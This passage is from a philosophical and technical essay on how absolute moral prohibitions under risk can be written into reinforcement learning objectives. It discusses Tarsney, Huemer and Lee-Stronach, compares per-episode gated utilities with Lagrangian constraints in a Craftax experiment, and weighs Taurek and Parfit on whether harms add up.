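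Tarsney proposes a separate principle for that problem, Minimalism, under which an agent's duties apply to one choice at a time. A series of choices is permissible if each choice in it is. He argues that absolutists already think this way. They hold that a person must not tell a lie now, even if it would save her from telling five equally bad lies later, so they don't add up wrongs even within one person's life. If he is right, an absolutist doesn't need an aggregation rule.

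Strictly, this supports judging every choice separately, whereas the agents in the next section learn to judge every episode separately. An episode of 1,000 steps may contain 1,000 choices, and an agent that runs a 0.1 per cent risk of a violation at each step has a 63 per cent chance of at least one during the episode.

Minimalism also needs an account of what counts as one choice. Tarsney says that the marksman who can kill both skiers with one bullet still makes two choices, because he controls the fate of each skier independently. If he can only shoot both or neither, he makes one choice, and it carries the full 7.84 per cent. He may therefore kill both with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive, but he thinks that absolutists have nothing better. He supports this with a chain of cases in which each step seems to follow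 from the one before:

1. An agent may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people.
2. A thousand agents may each do this, with different people and independent risks.
3. One agent may do it a thousand times in her life.
4. She may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. She may press a master button that has the same effect as all the others.
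6. She may press the master button when there are no others.
7. She may press it when the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. She may press it when she knows their names.

At the end she kills ten innocent people for certain in order to save 10,000, which no absolutist can accept. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop is before the sixth step.

When the designer of a learning agent releases a policy for 1,000 episodes, her choice resembles pressing the master button. If she can switch the agent off for individual episodes, she makes a thousand choices that each carry a 1 per cent risk, and a 5 per cent threshold permits them all. If she can only release the policy or withhold it, she makes one choice with a 99.996 per cent chance of a violation, which the threshold forbids. Adding an off switch that she never uses would therefore make the release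 permissible without making anyone safer. This is a strong reason for designers not to rely on Minimalism, even if Minimalism is the best that an absolutist can do.

### Giving the prohibition a weight

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolutism. If certainly killing an innocent person counts against an act with finite weight $W$, then a probability $p$ of killing one counts with weight $pW$. Suppose the marksman would kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others, so that $W$ is 1,000 lives. If the probability that a skier is innocent is 4 per cent, the weight against shooting him is 40 lives and shooting saves ten, so the marksman should not shoot. At 0.9 per cent the weight is only 9 lives, so he should. Shooting two skiers doubles both the weight and the number of lives saved, so the verdict stays the same however many shots, bullets or episodes there are.

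The drawback is that no prohibition holds in every case, since a large enough benefit can always outweigh it. Huemer accepts this, because rights can still be so weighty that only extreme circumstances override them. Tarsney objects that such a view loses most of what made deontology distinctive.

Lee-Stronach defends absolutism with two other rules. One gives what is right lexical priority over what is good: the agent first minimises expected wrongdoing, and considers benefits only to break ties. This rule gives the same verdict whether several acts are described separately or as one. But it also lets the smallest difference in risk outweigh any number of lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this implausibly fanatical, and reports that Lee-Stronach has elsewhere combined the rule with neglect of very small probabilities. That makes the rule less extreme, but someone must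 then decide whether to assess a risk over one episode or over a thousand when judging if it is small enough to neglect.

The other rule puts a ceiling on the value of doing good. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) use such a ceiling to fit absolutism into orthodox expected utility theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved then justifies killing an innocent person for certain, but a large enough number can justify up to a 10 per cent risk of killing one.

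With many episodes, the result depends on whether the ceiling on the value of good applies to each episode or to the total. Suppose each episode carries a 1 per cent risk of killing someone and saves people whose rescue is worth 20. Every episode is permissible if the agent judges it separately, since the expected harm is only 10. But if the agent judges them together, ten episodes have an expected harm of 100, which is as much as any amount of good can be worth, so the tenth can't be justified however many people the agent saves.

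Lee-Stronach's reason for the ceiling is that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If a society owes its happiness to the torture of a child, that happiness does little or nothing to justify the torture. This reasoning is plausible when the wrong produces the good. But a ceiling on the total also makes today's rescue count for less because the same robot saved other people last year, and the reasoning is less plausible as a defense of that effect.

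### Writing the prohibition into an objective

A designer has to turn one of these views into something an algorithm can use. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) uses the example of a robot that carries a parcel over a narrow bridge. If the robot bumps into people on the bridge, they may fall into the water. Others fall in by accident and will drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot therefore has a duty not to push anyone off and a duty to rescue.

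The simplest method is a penalty. Suppose the robot can earn at most 10 points on a trip and loses 1,000 for pushing someone into the water. It can then never gain from an action that is certain to push someone in. A penalty larger than anything the agent could earn works like Lee-Stronach's ceiling, and in this limited sense a reward can express an absolute prohibition. But the robot will still accept a 0.9 per cent risk of pushing someone in for the full 10 points, because its expected return is 10 − 9 = 1, and over 1,000 such trips it will push about nine people into the water. An infinite penalty doesn't help because, as Tarsney notes about infinite values in general, even a tiny risk then has an expected value of minus infinity. Certain wrongdoing has the same expected value, so the agent has no reason to prefer the tiny risk.

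A constraint treats violations separately from the reward. If the designer requires the chance of a violation to stay below 5 per cent in each episode, she has adopted the threshold view and applied it to each episode separately. If she requires the chance to be zero, she has adopted the rule that forbids any risk, and there may be no policy that satisfies it.

The third method is to ban actions. Dargasz suggests enforcing the duty not to push people with shielding, a technique that blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them. The robot can't fulfil the duty to rescue merely by refraining from something, so Dargasz treats it as a task to learn from rewards. Shielding works well when the robot can see who is on the bridge, but in fog the designer must again decide how probable a collision has to be before the shield blocks a step. The marksman's case is harder still. A ban on shooting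 would let ten people die even when the skier is almost certainly a murderer, and a ban on shooting innocent people depends on whether the skier is innocent, which the marksman can't observe.

Dargasz remarks that using rewards to instil ethical behaviour fits naturally with consequentialism. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that goodness comes in degrees while rightness does not, which helps to explain why. A penalty of 1,000 strongly discourages pushing someone, but it doesn't mark the act as wrong, and a higher reward could make the act worthwhile.

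Even absolutists will find it hard to avoid degrees of wrongness. Suppose every available action carries a risk above the 5 per cent threshold, one at 6 per cent and another at 60. Calling both wrong doesn't help the agent choose between them. One of Lee-Stronach's requirements for an adequate theory is that it permit only the less wrongful of two otherwise equally good acts. An algorithm that learns by small improvements needs the same ranking, because it has to treat 6 per cent as better than 60 before it can find a policy below 5.

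Counting violations can also miss some of what a deontologist objects to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who recklessly endangers another person and, by luck, does no harm. A deontologist may say he has wronged her anyway. On that view, a robot that races past people on the bridge in 100 episodes and hits one of them has committed 100 wrongs, although the usual cost function records one. A designer who agrees should attach the cost to passing people too fast or too closely, whether or not anyone falls in.

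## A limit for each episode: the Craftax experiment

A designer who can detect every violation still has to decide whether to limit the average number of violations across episodes or the number in each episode. Singh and colleagues compared these two limits in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials, makes better tools and deals with the creatures it meets. The agent earns points mainly for achievements, and an episode ends when its character dies or time runs out.

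### Three dilemmas and four ways of training

Each of the three dilemmas was meant to make a forbidden act useful to the agent. In No Killing, the agent commits a violation when it kills a harmless creature such as a cow, bat or snail. These creatures are an easy source of food, but the agent can do well without killing them by growing plants instead. In Sustainability, it may harvest eight units of wood per episode, and every further unit is a violation. In Proportional Force, it may kill hostile creatures nearby, but killing one more than five tiles away is a violation. This rule depends on distance rather than threat, so shooting back at a distant attacker counts as an unprovoked attack.

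Craftax's own achievement list records only the first kill of each kind of creature in an episode, so an agent that killed nine cows would look the same as one that killed one. Singh and colleagues therefore kept their own count of deaths, including when two happened in the same step.

They trained agents in four ways:

| Method | Treatment of violations in training | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with stopping | Each costs 10 points, and the episode may end | Ends at the first violation, at the fourth, or never |
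| Weighted sum | Each costs 10 points times a weight | Weights 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 |
| Lagrangian | An adjustable penalty limits the average per episode | Limits 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 |
| Gated utility | Return counts only while the episode is within its limit | Limits 0, 1, 2 and 4 |

The return here is the game score alone, without penalties.

### Averaging first or judging each episode first

A utility is a function that turns several results into one score. In this experiment the results are an episode's return $R$ and its number of violations $V$. With $u$ for the utility, the designer can combine many episodes in two ways:

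$$\text{SER} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[R], \mathbb{E}[V]\big), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(R,V)\big].$$

Scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR) correspond to the two orders of calculation in the example of squared violations. SER averages over episodes and then applies $u$, while ESR applies $u$ to each episode and then averages. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference.

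With other utilities, the choice between SER and ESR can reverse a ranking. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy has the higher average return on both objectives but a utility of zero in every episode. This can happen if the utility multiplies the two returns and each episode produces only one of them. The policy then ranks higher under SER but lower under ESR.

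In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) contrast a company that edits large numbers of videos every day with a patient who has a treatment once. SER suits the company because it cares about its average power use and speed, while ESR suits the patient because she gets only one outcome. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) quotes the survey's advice to use SER if a policy will run many times and its returns accumulate across episodes, and ESR if either condition fails. Craftax agents run thousands of episodes, so the case for ESR depends on whether harms accumulate across episodes. Singh and colleagues hold that they do not, because good conduct in one episode does not restore a creature killed in another.

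Harm can also depend on several timescales at once. In an example from Mertens and colleagues, a worker who handles toxic substances may suffer from a high dose on one day, a high total in one month or a moderate average over years. If a month is one episode, limiting the daily danger requires a utility at every step, limiting the monthly danger requires ESR, and limiting the long-term danger requires SER. Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer must watch all three, and that existing methods handle only one at a time.

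### Why a sum cannot express the limit

Suppose a steady agent commits exactly one violation in every episode. An erratic agent commits none or two, depending on a fair coin. Both have a return of 34 in every episode, and both average one violation. If each violation costs $\lambda$ points, the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[V] = 34 - \lambda$$

for both agents, whatever $\lambda$ is. Yet under a limit of one violation per episode, the steady agent always complies and the erratic agent breaks the limit half the time. No choice of $\lambda$ makes the sum favour the steady agent. A cap on the average doesn't help either, because both averages are the same.

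The argument assumes that every violation carries the same penalty. A designer could penalize only the second violation, but the reward for an act would then depend on what the agent had done earlier in the episode.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more general results about rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. One theorem covers rules that, like SER, compare policies by their average returns on several rewards. A single reward can rank all policies as such a rule does only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those averages. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes giving one reward absolute priority over another, judging a policy by its worst average, and maximising one average subject to a limit on another.

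Their other theorem concerns transformations of each episode's return, as under ESR. If a new reward must rank all conceivable episodes in the same order as an old one, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the new return can differ from the old one only by a positive factor and an added constant. A designer therefore cannot use a reward of this kind to square the number of violations so that clustered harms count more.

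Both theorems have exceptions that matter in practice. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly because training seldom finds the best one. If the reward only has to make one particular policy the best, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. The theorems also apply only to a fixed description of the situation. In a tree-shaped environment, each situation can arise in only one way, so it reveals everything that went before, and a reward can transform the return much more freely.

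### A price that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method enforces an expected-cost constraint, here an average of at most $d$ violations per episode. As in Safety Gym, it subtracts an adjustable penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each violation. After every update of the policy, the algorithm also updates $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\ \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar V - d))\big).$$

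$\bar V$ is the average number of violations in recently completed episodes, $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the upper bound on $\lambda$. With a limit of 0.5, $\lambda$ rises by $1.5\eta$ if recent episodes averaged 2 violations and falls by $0.2\eta$ if they averaged 0.3.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes the mathematics behind this as a problem in which the policy is chosen to improve the combined score and $\lambda$ is chosen to make it as bad as possible. For a policy over the limit, a larger $\lambda$ always makes the score worse, so a policy can never gain by breaking the limit. For a policy safely below the limit, the worst value of $\lambda$ is zero, and the penalty disappears. In Craftax, $\lambda$ stayed near zero when the agent would have stayed within the limit anyway.

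At any given moment, though, the policy is learning to maximise a sum in which every violation carries the same penalty. The algorithm adjusts that penalty to produce the desired average, so it does not distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one.

### A utility with a gate

To express a per-episode limit, Singh and colleagues used a utility that almost cancels an episode's return once the agent has gone over. For a limit of $k$ violations, it is

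$$u(R,V) = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - V)\big)\,R - cV, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The factor $\sigma$ is close to one while the agent is within its limit and close to zero once it exceeds it. With a limit of one, $\sigma$ is about 0.998 after one violation and 0.002 after two. Each violation also deducts $c$ points, even within the limit. Singh and colleagues set $c$ to 10 for a limit of zero and to 1 for the looser limits, so that an agent could still gain from using its allowance. They chose all these numbers by hand.

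In an episode with a return of 34, the utility under a limit of one is 34 with no violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two. The steady and the erratic agent then score as follows:

| Calculation | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $34 - 10V$, in either order | 24 | 24 |
| Gated utility of the averages (SER) | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Average of the gated utilities (ESR) | 32.9 | 16.0 |

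Both agents average one violation per episode, so both pass the gate if the designer averages before applying it. For the gate to affect the comparison, she has to apply it to each episode.

The final score under this objective is still an average over episodes, so other episodes can make up for one that breaks the limit, although Singh and colleagues say they cannot. Suppose one policy always commits one violation and has a return of 34, which gives it a score of 32.9. Another has a return of 35, but commits two violations in 2 per cent of its episodes and one in the rest. Its score is about 33.2, so training favours the second policy. The gate is a strong deterrent, because it raises the penalty for the second violation from one point to about 35. But a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh a small risk of breaking the limit, as it could with the large penalty for pushing people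 off the bridge.

### Rewards that add up to the utility

The gated utility belongs to a whole episode, while PPO, the training algorithm in all these runs, learns from a reward at every step. Singh and colleagues bridge the gap by calculating the utility of the totals so far and rewarding the agent for each change in it. If $R_t$ and $V_t$ are the running totals after step $t$, the reward for that step is

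$$r_t = u(R_t, V_t) - u(R_{t-1}, V_{t-1}).$$

When these rewards are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the utility of the final totals remains, because the utility at the start is zero. An invented episode with a limit of one shows the effect:

| Event | Return so far | Violations so far | Utility so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes tools | 10 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
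| Kills a cow | 12 | 1 | 10.97 | 0.97 |
| Finds iron | 20 | 1 | 18.95 | 7.98 |
| Kills another cow | 22 | 2 | −1.95 | −20.90 |
| Finds diamonds | 30 | 2 | −1.93 | 0.02 |

The rewards in the last column add up to −1.93, the utility of the episode. The second kill takes away more than the agent had earned until then, and later successes add almost nothing. Ending the episode at a violation would be milder in one respect, since the agent would lose its future rewards but keep those it already had.

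Killing a cow brings a reward of 0.97 the first time and −20.90 the second, although the two cows may look alike on the screen. An agent that saw only the screen could not learn when to stop, so Singh and colleagues added the running totals of return and penalties to the agent's observations.

There is also a mathematical reason. Most learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a non-linear utility of the whole return cannot be split this way. Once the totals are part of the situation, the step-by-step rewards restore the split. Adding the totals also puts the method outside the theorems of Skalse and Abate, who do not allow the designer to enlarge the description of the situation.

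The rewards add up exactly only without discounting, but the main runs used a discount factor of 0.99. Singh and colleagues repeated some runs without discounting and estimate the bias from discounting at up to 3 or 4 points of return. The bias lowered return by about 3 points on No Killing, with no change in compliance, but improved the results on Sustainability.

Sootla and colleagues use a similar record to enforce a stricter limit. Their agent observes how much of its harm budget remains in the episode. Exceeding the budget brings an infinite penalty, so any policy that might exceed it is infinitely bad on average. Their example is landing a plane, where a 99 per cent chance of success may not be enough. A computer cannot train with an infinite penalty, so they use a large finite one, which makes the solution approximate. Singh and colleagues leave testing this method to future work.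 It would be the most informative comparison for the gated utility, because both are designed for limits on single episodes.

### The training runs and the shared frontier

Singh and colleagues carried out 183 training runs of a billion steps of play each, training every setting three times from different random starting points. Thirty runs covered penalties with stopping and agents with no ethical rule, 45 covered weighted sums, 36 covered the Lagrangian method and 36 covered gated utilities. The remaining 36 were controls, 18 for discounting and 18 for the extra information the agent observes.

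After training, all agents played a version of the game that counted violations but didn't punish them or end the episode because of them. For each setting, the three runs together produced about 2,400 complete test episodes.

On No Killing, the agent without an ethical rule had an average return of 37.1 and killed at least one harmless creature in 95 per cent of episodes. Agents that avoided nearly all violations had lower returns, between 31.5 and 31.9 for penalties with stopping and about 31 for the strictest weighted sums and gated utilities. When Singh and colleagues plotted average return against average violations, agents from all four methods lay close to one curve, which they call the frontier.

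They had expected this. Average return and average violations are both sums over steps, so some weighting of the two can reach any of the best trade-offs between them. If a gated utility had done clearly better on these averages, that would have suggested its competitors were badly tuned.

### Violations per episode on No Killing

Differences appeared when Singh and colleagues looked at individual episodes. They compared three agents with similar returns:

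| Agent | Return | At least one violation | More than one | Average in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated utility, limit of one | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Episodes lasted about 330 steps on average, so the shares of episodes with at least one violation are consistent with the rates of 1.7, 1.6 and 3.0 violations per thousand steps.

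The gated agent broke the limit in about 4 episodes per thousand, the Lagrangian agent in 13 and the weighted-sum agent in 138. The gated agent never committed three violations in an episode, while the weighted-sum agent did so in at least 1.7 per cent of episodes. The last column adds little independent evidence. For the gated and Lagrangian agents, the worst tenth of episodes consists of the few over the limit and many with exactly one violation, so its average follows almost directly from the share over the limit.

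The large gap between the gated agent and the weighted-sum agent is partly due to the number of violations. The weighted-sum agent committed over 900 per thousand episodes, compared with roughly 560 for the gated agent, and earned about one point more. The Lagrangian agent is the better comparison because its return is almost the same as the gated agent's.

The Lagrangian agent also committed slightly fewer violations, roughly 500 per thousand episodes. On these figures, the gated utility prevented nine breaches of the limit per thousand episodes but added about sixty violations. A designer who adds up harms would choose the Lagrangian agent, while one who enforces the limit would choose the gated agent. Each agent had only three training runs, so the difference in total violations could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues report that the differences in the worst-tenth averages are statistically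 significant, though they acknowledge that three runs leave wide margins of error.

The Lagrangian method succeeded at its own task. It was designed to keep the average at or below 0.5 violations per episode, and the agent achieved about that. Some episodes had more than one violation because the objective limited only the average.

The gated agent lost 2.9 points of return compared with the agent without an ethical rule, and the Lagrangian agent lost 2.7. Singh and colleagues conclude that protecting single episodes causes no additional loss of return. But the margins of error are 1.1 and 1.7 points, so an additional loss of about a point could have gone undetected. The bias from discounting is also about as large as the whole loss.

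Loosening the limit did not raise the return. With limits of one, two and four violations, the gated agents had returns of 34.2, 34.0 and 33.2, while the average in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10. Singh and colleagues infer that most of the temptation lies in the first kill. That does not explain why the return fell, since an agent with a limit of four could have used the same policy as the agent with a limit of one and scored at least as well. The fall is probably due to chance or imperfect training.

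### Was it the objective or the extra information?

The gated agent observes its running totals and the other agents do not, so it might have done better only because it had more information. To test this, Singh and colleagues gave the same information to agents trained on a weighted sum. One such agent, with a return of 32.5, averaged 1.12 violations in the worst tenth of its episodes, compared with 1.18 for an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a return of 32.9. The extra information made little difference, and they attribute the gated agent's result to its objective.

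This is good evidence that the information alone is not enough, as the mathematics predicts. An agent that receives the same penalty for every violation has little reason to change its behavior based on how many it has already committed. The comparison would be stronger if the control had reached the gated agent's return of 34.2, where violations were more frequent.

### Sustainability and Proportional Force

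The gap looked much larger on Sustainability. An agent without an ethical rule took about five units of wood too many per episode. In the worst tenth of its episodes, the gated agent with a return of about 34.5 averaged 1.14 violations, while the Lagrangian agent with the closest return averaged 3.73.

Singh and colleagues also write that the gated agent had more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes and the Lagrangian agent in 55 per cent. The first figure cannot be right as worded, because if a tenth of the episodes had two or more violations, the worst tenth would average at least 2. The figures would make sense if they referred to episodes with at least one violation.

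On that reading, the gated agent averaged about 0.11 violations per episode. The Lagrangian agent averaged at least 0.82, because the worst tenth of its episodes add 0.37 to the average and another 45 per cent had at least one violation each, which adds at least 0.45. It therefore committed at least seven times as many violations for the same return. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about clustering, because an agent with far fewer violations will usually have better worst episodes too. If both agents had been on the same frontier, similar returns should have come with similar average violations. One training run on this dilemma also collapsed.

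The gated agent hardly used its allowance on Sustainability. An extra unit of wood was worth about 1.1 points there, and the penalty for a violation within the limit was 1 point, so breaking the rule brought little net gain. On No Killing, a violation was worth about 2.5 points. The evidence that a gated utility changes how violations are spread across episodes therefore comes mainly from No Killing, a single dilemma in one game.

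Proportional Force did not test the limit, because even without an ethical rule the agent killed a distant enemy only about once in 70,000 steps. The dilemma did expose a weakness in a variant of the method, in which a small neural network learns the utility instead of using the formula. Singh and colleagues trained the network on pairs of episodes and labelled the better one using their own rule, so the network reproduced their stated view rather than revealing anyone's moral preferences.

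On No Killing, the learned version of the strict utility worked about as well as the formula, with a return of 31.1 against 30.9. For Proportional Force, however, the training episodes never contained more than one violation. For an episode with a return of 40, the network assigned a utility of −26.2 to one violation and −21.9 to three, so it ranked the more harmful episode higher. The agent trained on this utility lost about 1.5 points of return and was no safer.

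## Does it matter morally which episode a harm falls in?

Singh and colleagues judge each Craftax episode separately, on the premise that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. They apply this premise only to ethical harms. For constraints on long-run use of power or bandwidth, they accept that savings in one episode make up for excess in another, and they recommend using the average across episodes. The premise is hard to deny for killing, but it is far from enough to justify a separate limit for each episode.

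### Offsetting and clustering

The premise rules out offsetting, and a plain total of harms already does that. A clean episode adds zero to the total, so a total of two killings is still two after a thousand clean episodes. Offsetting occurs when designers divide the total by a number of episodes that the agent can increase, or when they include rewards in the same sum, so that finding iron can make up for killing a cow. They can avoid both and still add up harms.

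A limit on the average number of violations is a harder case. If the limit is an average of one per episode over ten episodes, an agent that commits none in the first nine may commit ten in the last. Its earlier good conduct doesn't cancel those violations, but it does make them permissible, which someone might also call offsetting. A limit of one violation in each episode has the same effect on a smaller scale, because an agent that has behaved well for 300 steps may then kill a cow. If good conduct can never make a killing permissible, both limits are wrong and the limit must be zero.

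Whether it is worse for harms to fall in the same episode is a separate question. Two harms occur whether one episode has two victims or two episodes have one victim each, and later good conduct undoes neither harm. Anyone who thinks the single-episode case is worse needs a further reason.

### What the Craftax figures can settle

The gated and Lagrangian agents from Craftax are a good test because they earned almost the same return, though the first had a limit for each episode and the second a limit on the average. Their violation rates were 0.0017 and 0.0016 per step, so the gated agent appears to kill about 6 per cent more creatures.

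That difference is too small to rely on. Both rates are rounded, so the real gap could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.0002. Over the test games, the reported rates amount to about 1,340 killings against 1,260. The table of rates gives no margin of error, so it doesn't show that the gap is larger than the normal variation between three training runs. Two of the paper's tables also appear to give different figures for the share of the gated agent's episodes with at least one killing, 56 per cent in one and 48 per cent in the other. The second figure would match the Lagrangian agent's.

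If the totals are really equal, the remaining difference is that the gated agent had fewer episodes with more than one killing. A designer who adds up harms is then indifferent between the two agents. A designer who prefers the gated agent must think that a second killing in one episode is worse than a first killing in another.

If the gap between 56 and 48 per cent is real, the gated agent has about 80 more episodes with a killing per thousand, and nine fewer with a second one. A second killing would therefore have to count about nine times as much as a first for the two differences to balance. Squaring the number of violations is not enough, because it gives the second killing only three times the weight of the first.

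### Cutting one episode into two

The effect of a per-episode limit also depends on where the engineers put the reset. Suppose the limit is one injury per episode, and two delivery robots each injure 20 people in ten days. Robot J injures one person every morning and another every afternoon. Robot K injures four people every second morning.

| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in ten days | 20 | 20 |
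| Episodes over the limit, with one reset a day | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Episodes over the limit, with an extra reset at noon | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

K does better with one reset a day and J with two, but the extra reset changes nothing for the people who were injured.

The gated utility from the Craftax experiment has the same problem. Under a limit of one violation, an episode with a return of 34 and two violations scores −1.9. If a reset falls between the two violations and divides the return equally, each half scores about 16, for a total of 31.9, even though there are still two violations.

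A Craftax episode ends when the agent dies or runs out of time, and neither event has any connection with the creatures the limit is supposed to protect. Under a limit of one kill per episode, an agent that usually survives for 330 steps is allowed to kill about three creatures per thousand steps, while one that usually dies after 165 steps is allowed about six. The limit therefore lets an agent kill more often if it is worse at surviving.

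A reset can still matter morally if it restores something. Craftax starts each episode with a fresh world, so an agent that takes too much wood in one episode doesn't damage the forest in the next. The limit of eight units per episode is in effect a limit per forest. A real forestry robot would return to the same trees after each reset. If its episodes lasted a day, it could take eight units every day without breaking the limit and eventually clear the forest.

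### What could make harms worse together

Total harm sometimes grows faster than the number of people injured. If a robot injures three people at once in a town with one ambulance, the third may die of an injury she would otherwise have survived. The extra harm arises because the injuries need the same ambulance in the same hour. Three robots could cause this emergency in three separate episodes, while one robot with a month-long episode might injure three people weeks apart and never cause it. Designers who can predict the extra death should count it as a further harm, which includes it in the total without any reference to episodes.

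Another reason is that the same person may be harmed repeatedly. A second injury can be worse for someone who hasn't recovered from the first, and it may be unfair that she has to bear both. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) imagines that many people were in agony yesterday, while one man had only minor pain. Today we can either spare him a day of agony or spare each of them a day of minor pain. Looking only at today, he is the one who would be worst off. But if we help the others, he will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain, the same as each of them will have had if we help him. Parfit concludes that we must compare whole lives to decide who would be worst off.

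Episodes are as poor a unit as days for measuring how concentrated harm is on one person. A robot can concentrate harm on one resident by injuring her on two separate trips, or spread it by injuring two residents on the same trip. The concern about concentrated harm also does not support the limit on killing in Craftax, because each creature can die only once.

Loss of trust depends on what people notice and how they connect it. Eight injuries in one afternoon might make residents refuse to share a corridor with the robot, when eight injuries over several years would not. But eight injuries in eight different buildings might alarm more people than eight in one. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed truck on separate trips, and the collisions led to a single recall. Lost trust is a further consequence that designers can add to the total if they can estimate it, but it doesn't make the injuries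 themselves worse.

The best argument for judging episodes separately is that some duties are owed on each occasion. A surgeon who has operated carefully on nine patients may not be careless with the tenth, because she owes each of them care. A per-episode limit can express such a duty if an episode is one operation or one passenger's journey, because the episode then happens to contain one person with a claim. But if two passengers share a car, each has a claim, and a passenger who changes cars halfway still has only one claim. The individualist reading of prohibitions, introduced with the case of the two skiers, also ties the limit to the person.

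This kind of duty also seldom allows even one violation. If killing a harmless creature wrongs it, the first creature killed in an episode is wronged as much as the second. The gated utility with a limit of one penalises the first killing only lightly, whereas a duty to each creature would require the full penalty for both.

### Do harms to different people add up?

These arguments assume that two injuries to two people are worse than one. *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) denies this. Taurek imagines that he owns a drug that can save either one stranger, David, who needs all of it, or five other strangers, who need a fifth each. Many people think he should save the five because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks for whom they would be worse. Each of the five would lose his own life, and so would David, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. Taurek would toss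 a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people instead of five.

If Taurek is right, designers should not minimise the total harm across episodes. But his view doesn't support the per-episode limit either, because counting the violations in an episode also means adding up harms to different victims. On his view, an episode with two deaths would be no worse than an episode with one.

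Parfit replies that we already understand such sums within a single life. Someone can reasonably judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, although she never feels all fifty at once. Parfit argues that another person's suffering adds to the total just as suffering at another time does. If a sum counted only when one person felt all of it, we could equally require that the person feel it all at one moment, and then a long illness would be no worse than its worst minute. The same reply works for episodes, since the fact that no one experiences the harm of ten episodes together doesn't show that ten injuries are no worse than one.

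Taurek also argues that if the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anybody, and so a third person may give it to him. Parfit answers that David's permission is to save himself, and a third person who saves David is saving someone else. Parfit also denies that saving the larger number fails to show equal concern, since each person counts for one and "that is why more count for more."

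Other critics reject part or all of Taurek's position. Cohen (2014) argues in *Don't Count on Taurek* that it leads to inconsistent choices. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a compromise in which numbers count but a coin toss also has moral value. That value might outweigh one extra life in a choice between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, but it would not justify a toss in every case.

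Taurek accepts a policy of saving the most people in some circumstances. In his example, a coastguard captain can evacuate either the many people at the north end of a volcanic island or the few at the south end. If the islanders bought the ship together, and none knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, they could all have agreed to this policy because it gave each person the best chance of rescue. Taurek can therefore say that the captain must go north without accepting that more deaths are worse.

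A designer who sets a policy for many episodes is more like the captain than the owner of the drug. Suppose 1,000 residents are equally exposed to a robot that will injure ten of them. Each resident has a 1 per cent chance of injury, whether the ten injuries happen on ten trips or on one. A resident who cares only about her own safety wants fewer injuries in total and would not accept any extra risk to have them spread over more trips.

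The agreement depends on equal exposure. Taurek points out that if most islanders live permanently in the north, the policy doesn't benefit southerners equally, so they could demand a lower contribution or other compensation. A resident who lives on the robot's only route could make the same complaint.

### Chances and outcomes

This complaint raises the question of whether fairness concerns people's chances or what finally happens to them. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe this as the difference between judging *ex ante*, before the uncertainty is resolved, and *ex post*, afterwards. Harsanyi and another economist, Peter Diamond, disagreed about this question in a case with two people.

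*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes a dispute between Harsanyi and Diamond. Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. From this he proved that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Diamond objected with an example in which a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people. It can give the good to the first person outright or toss a coin. Under Harsanyi's axioms the two policies are equally good, since exactly one person receives the good either way. Many people prefer the coin because it gives both a fair chance.

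Harsanyi replied that giving moral value to artificial lotteries leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent but still defend a preference for the coin. They replace one of his axioms with the requirement that if two options are equally good for society, and different people prefer different ones, an even lottery between them is better than either. Together with their other axioms, this makes social welfare a quadratic function of individual utilities. A simple function of this kind for two people is

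$$W = u_1 + u_2 + u_1u_2 .$$

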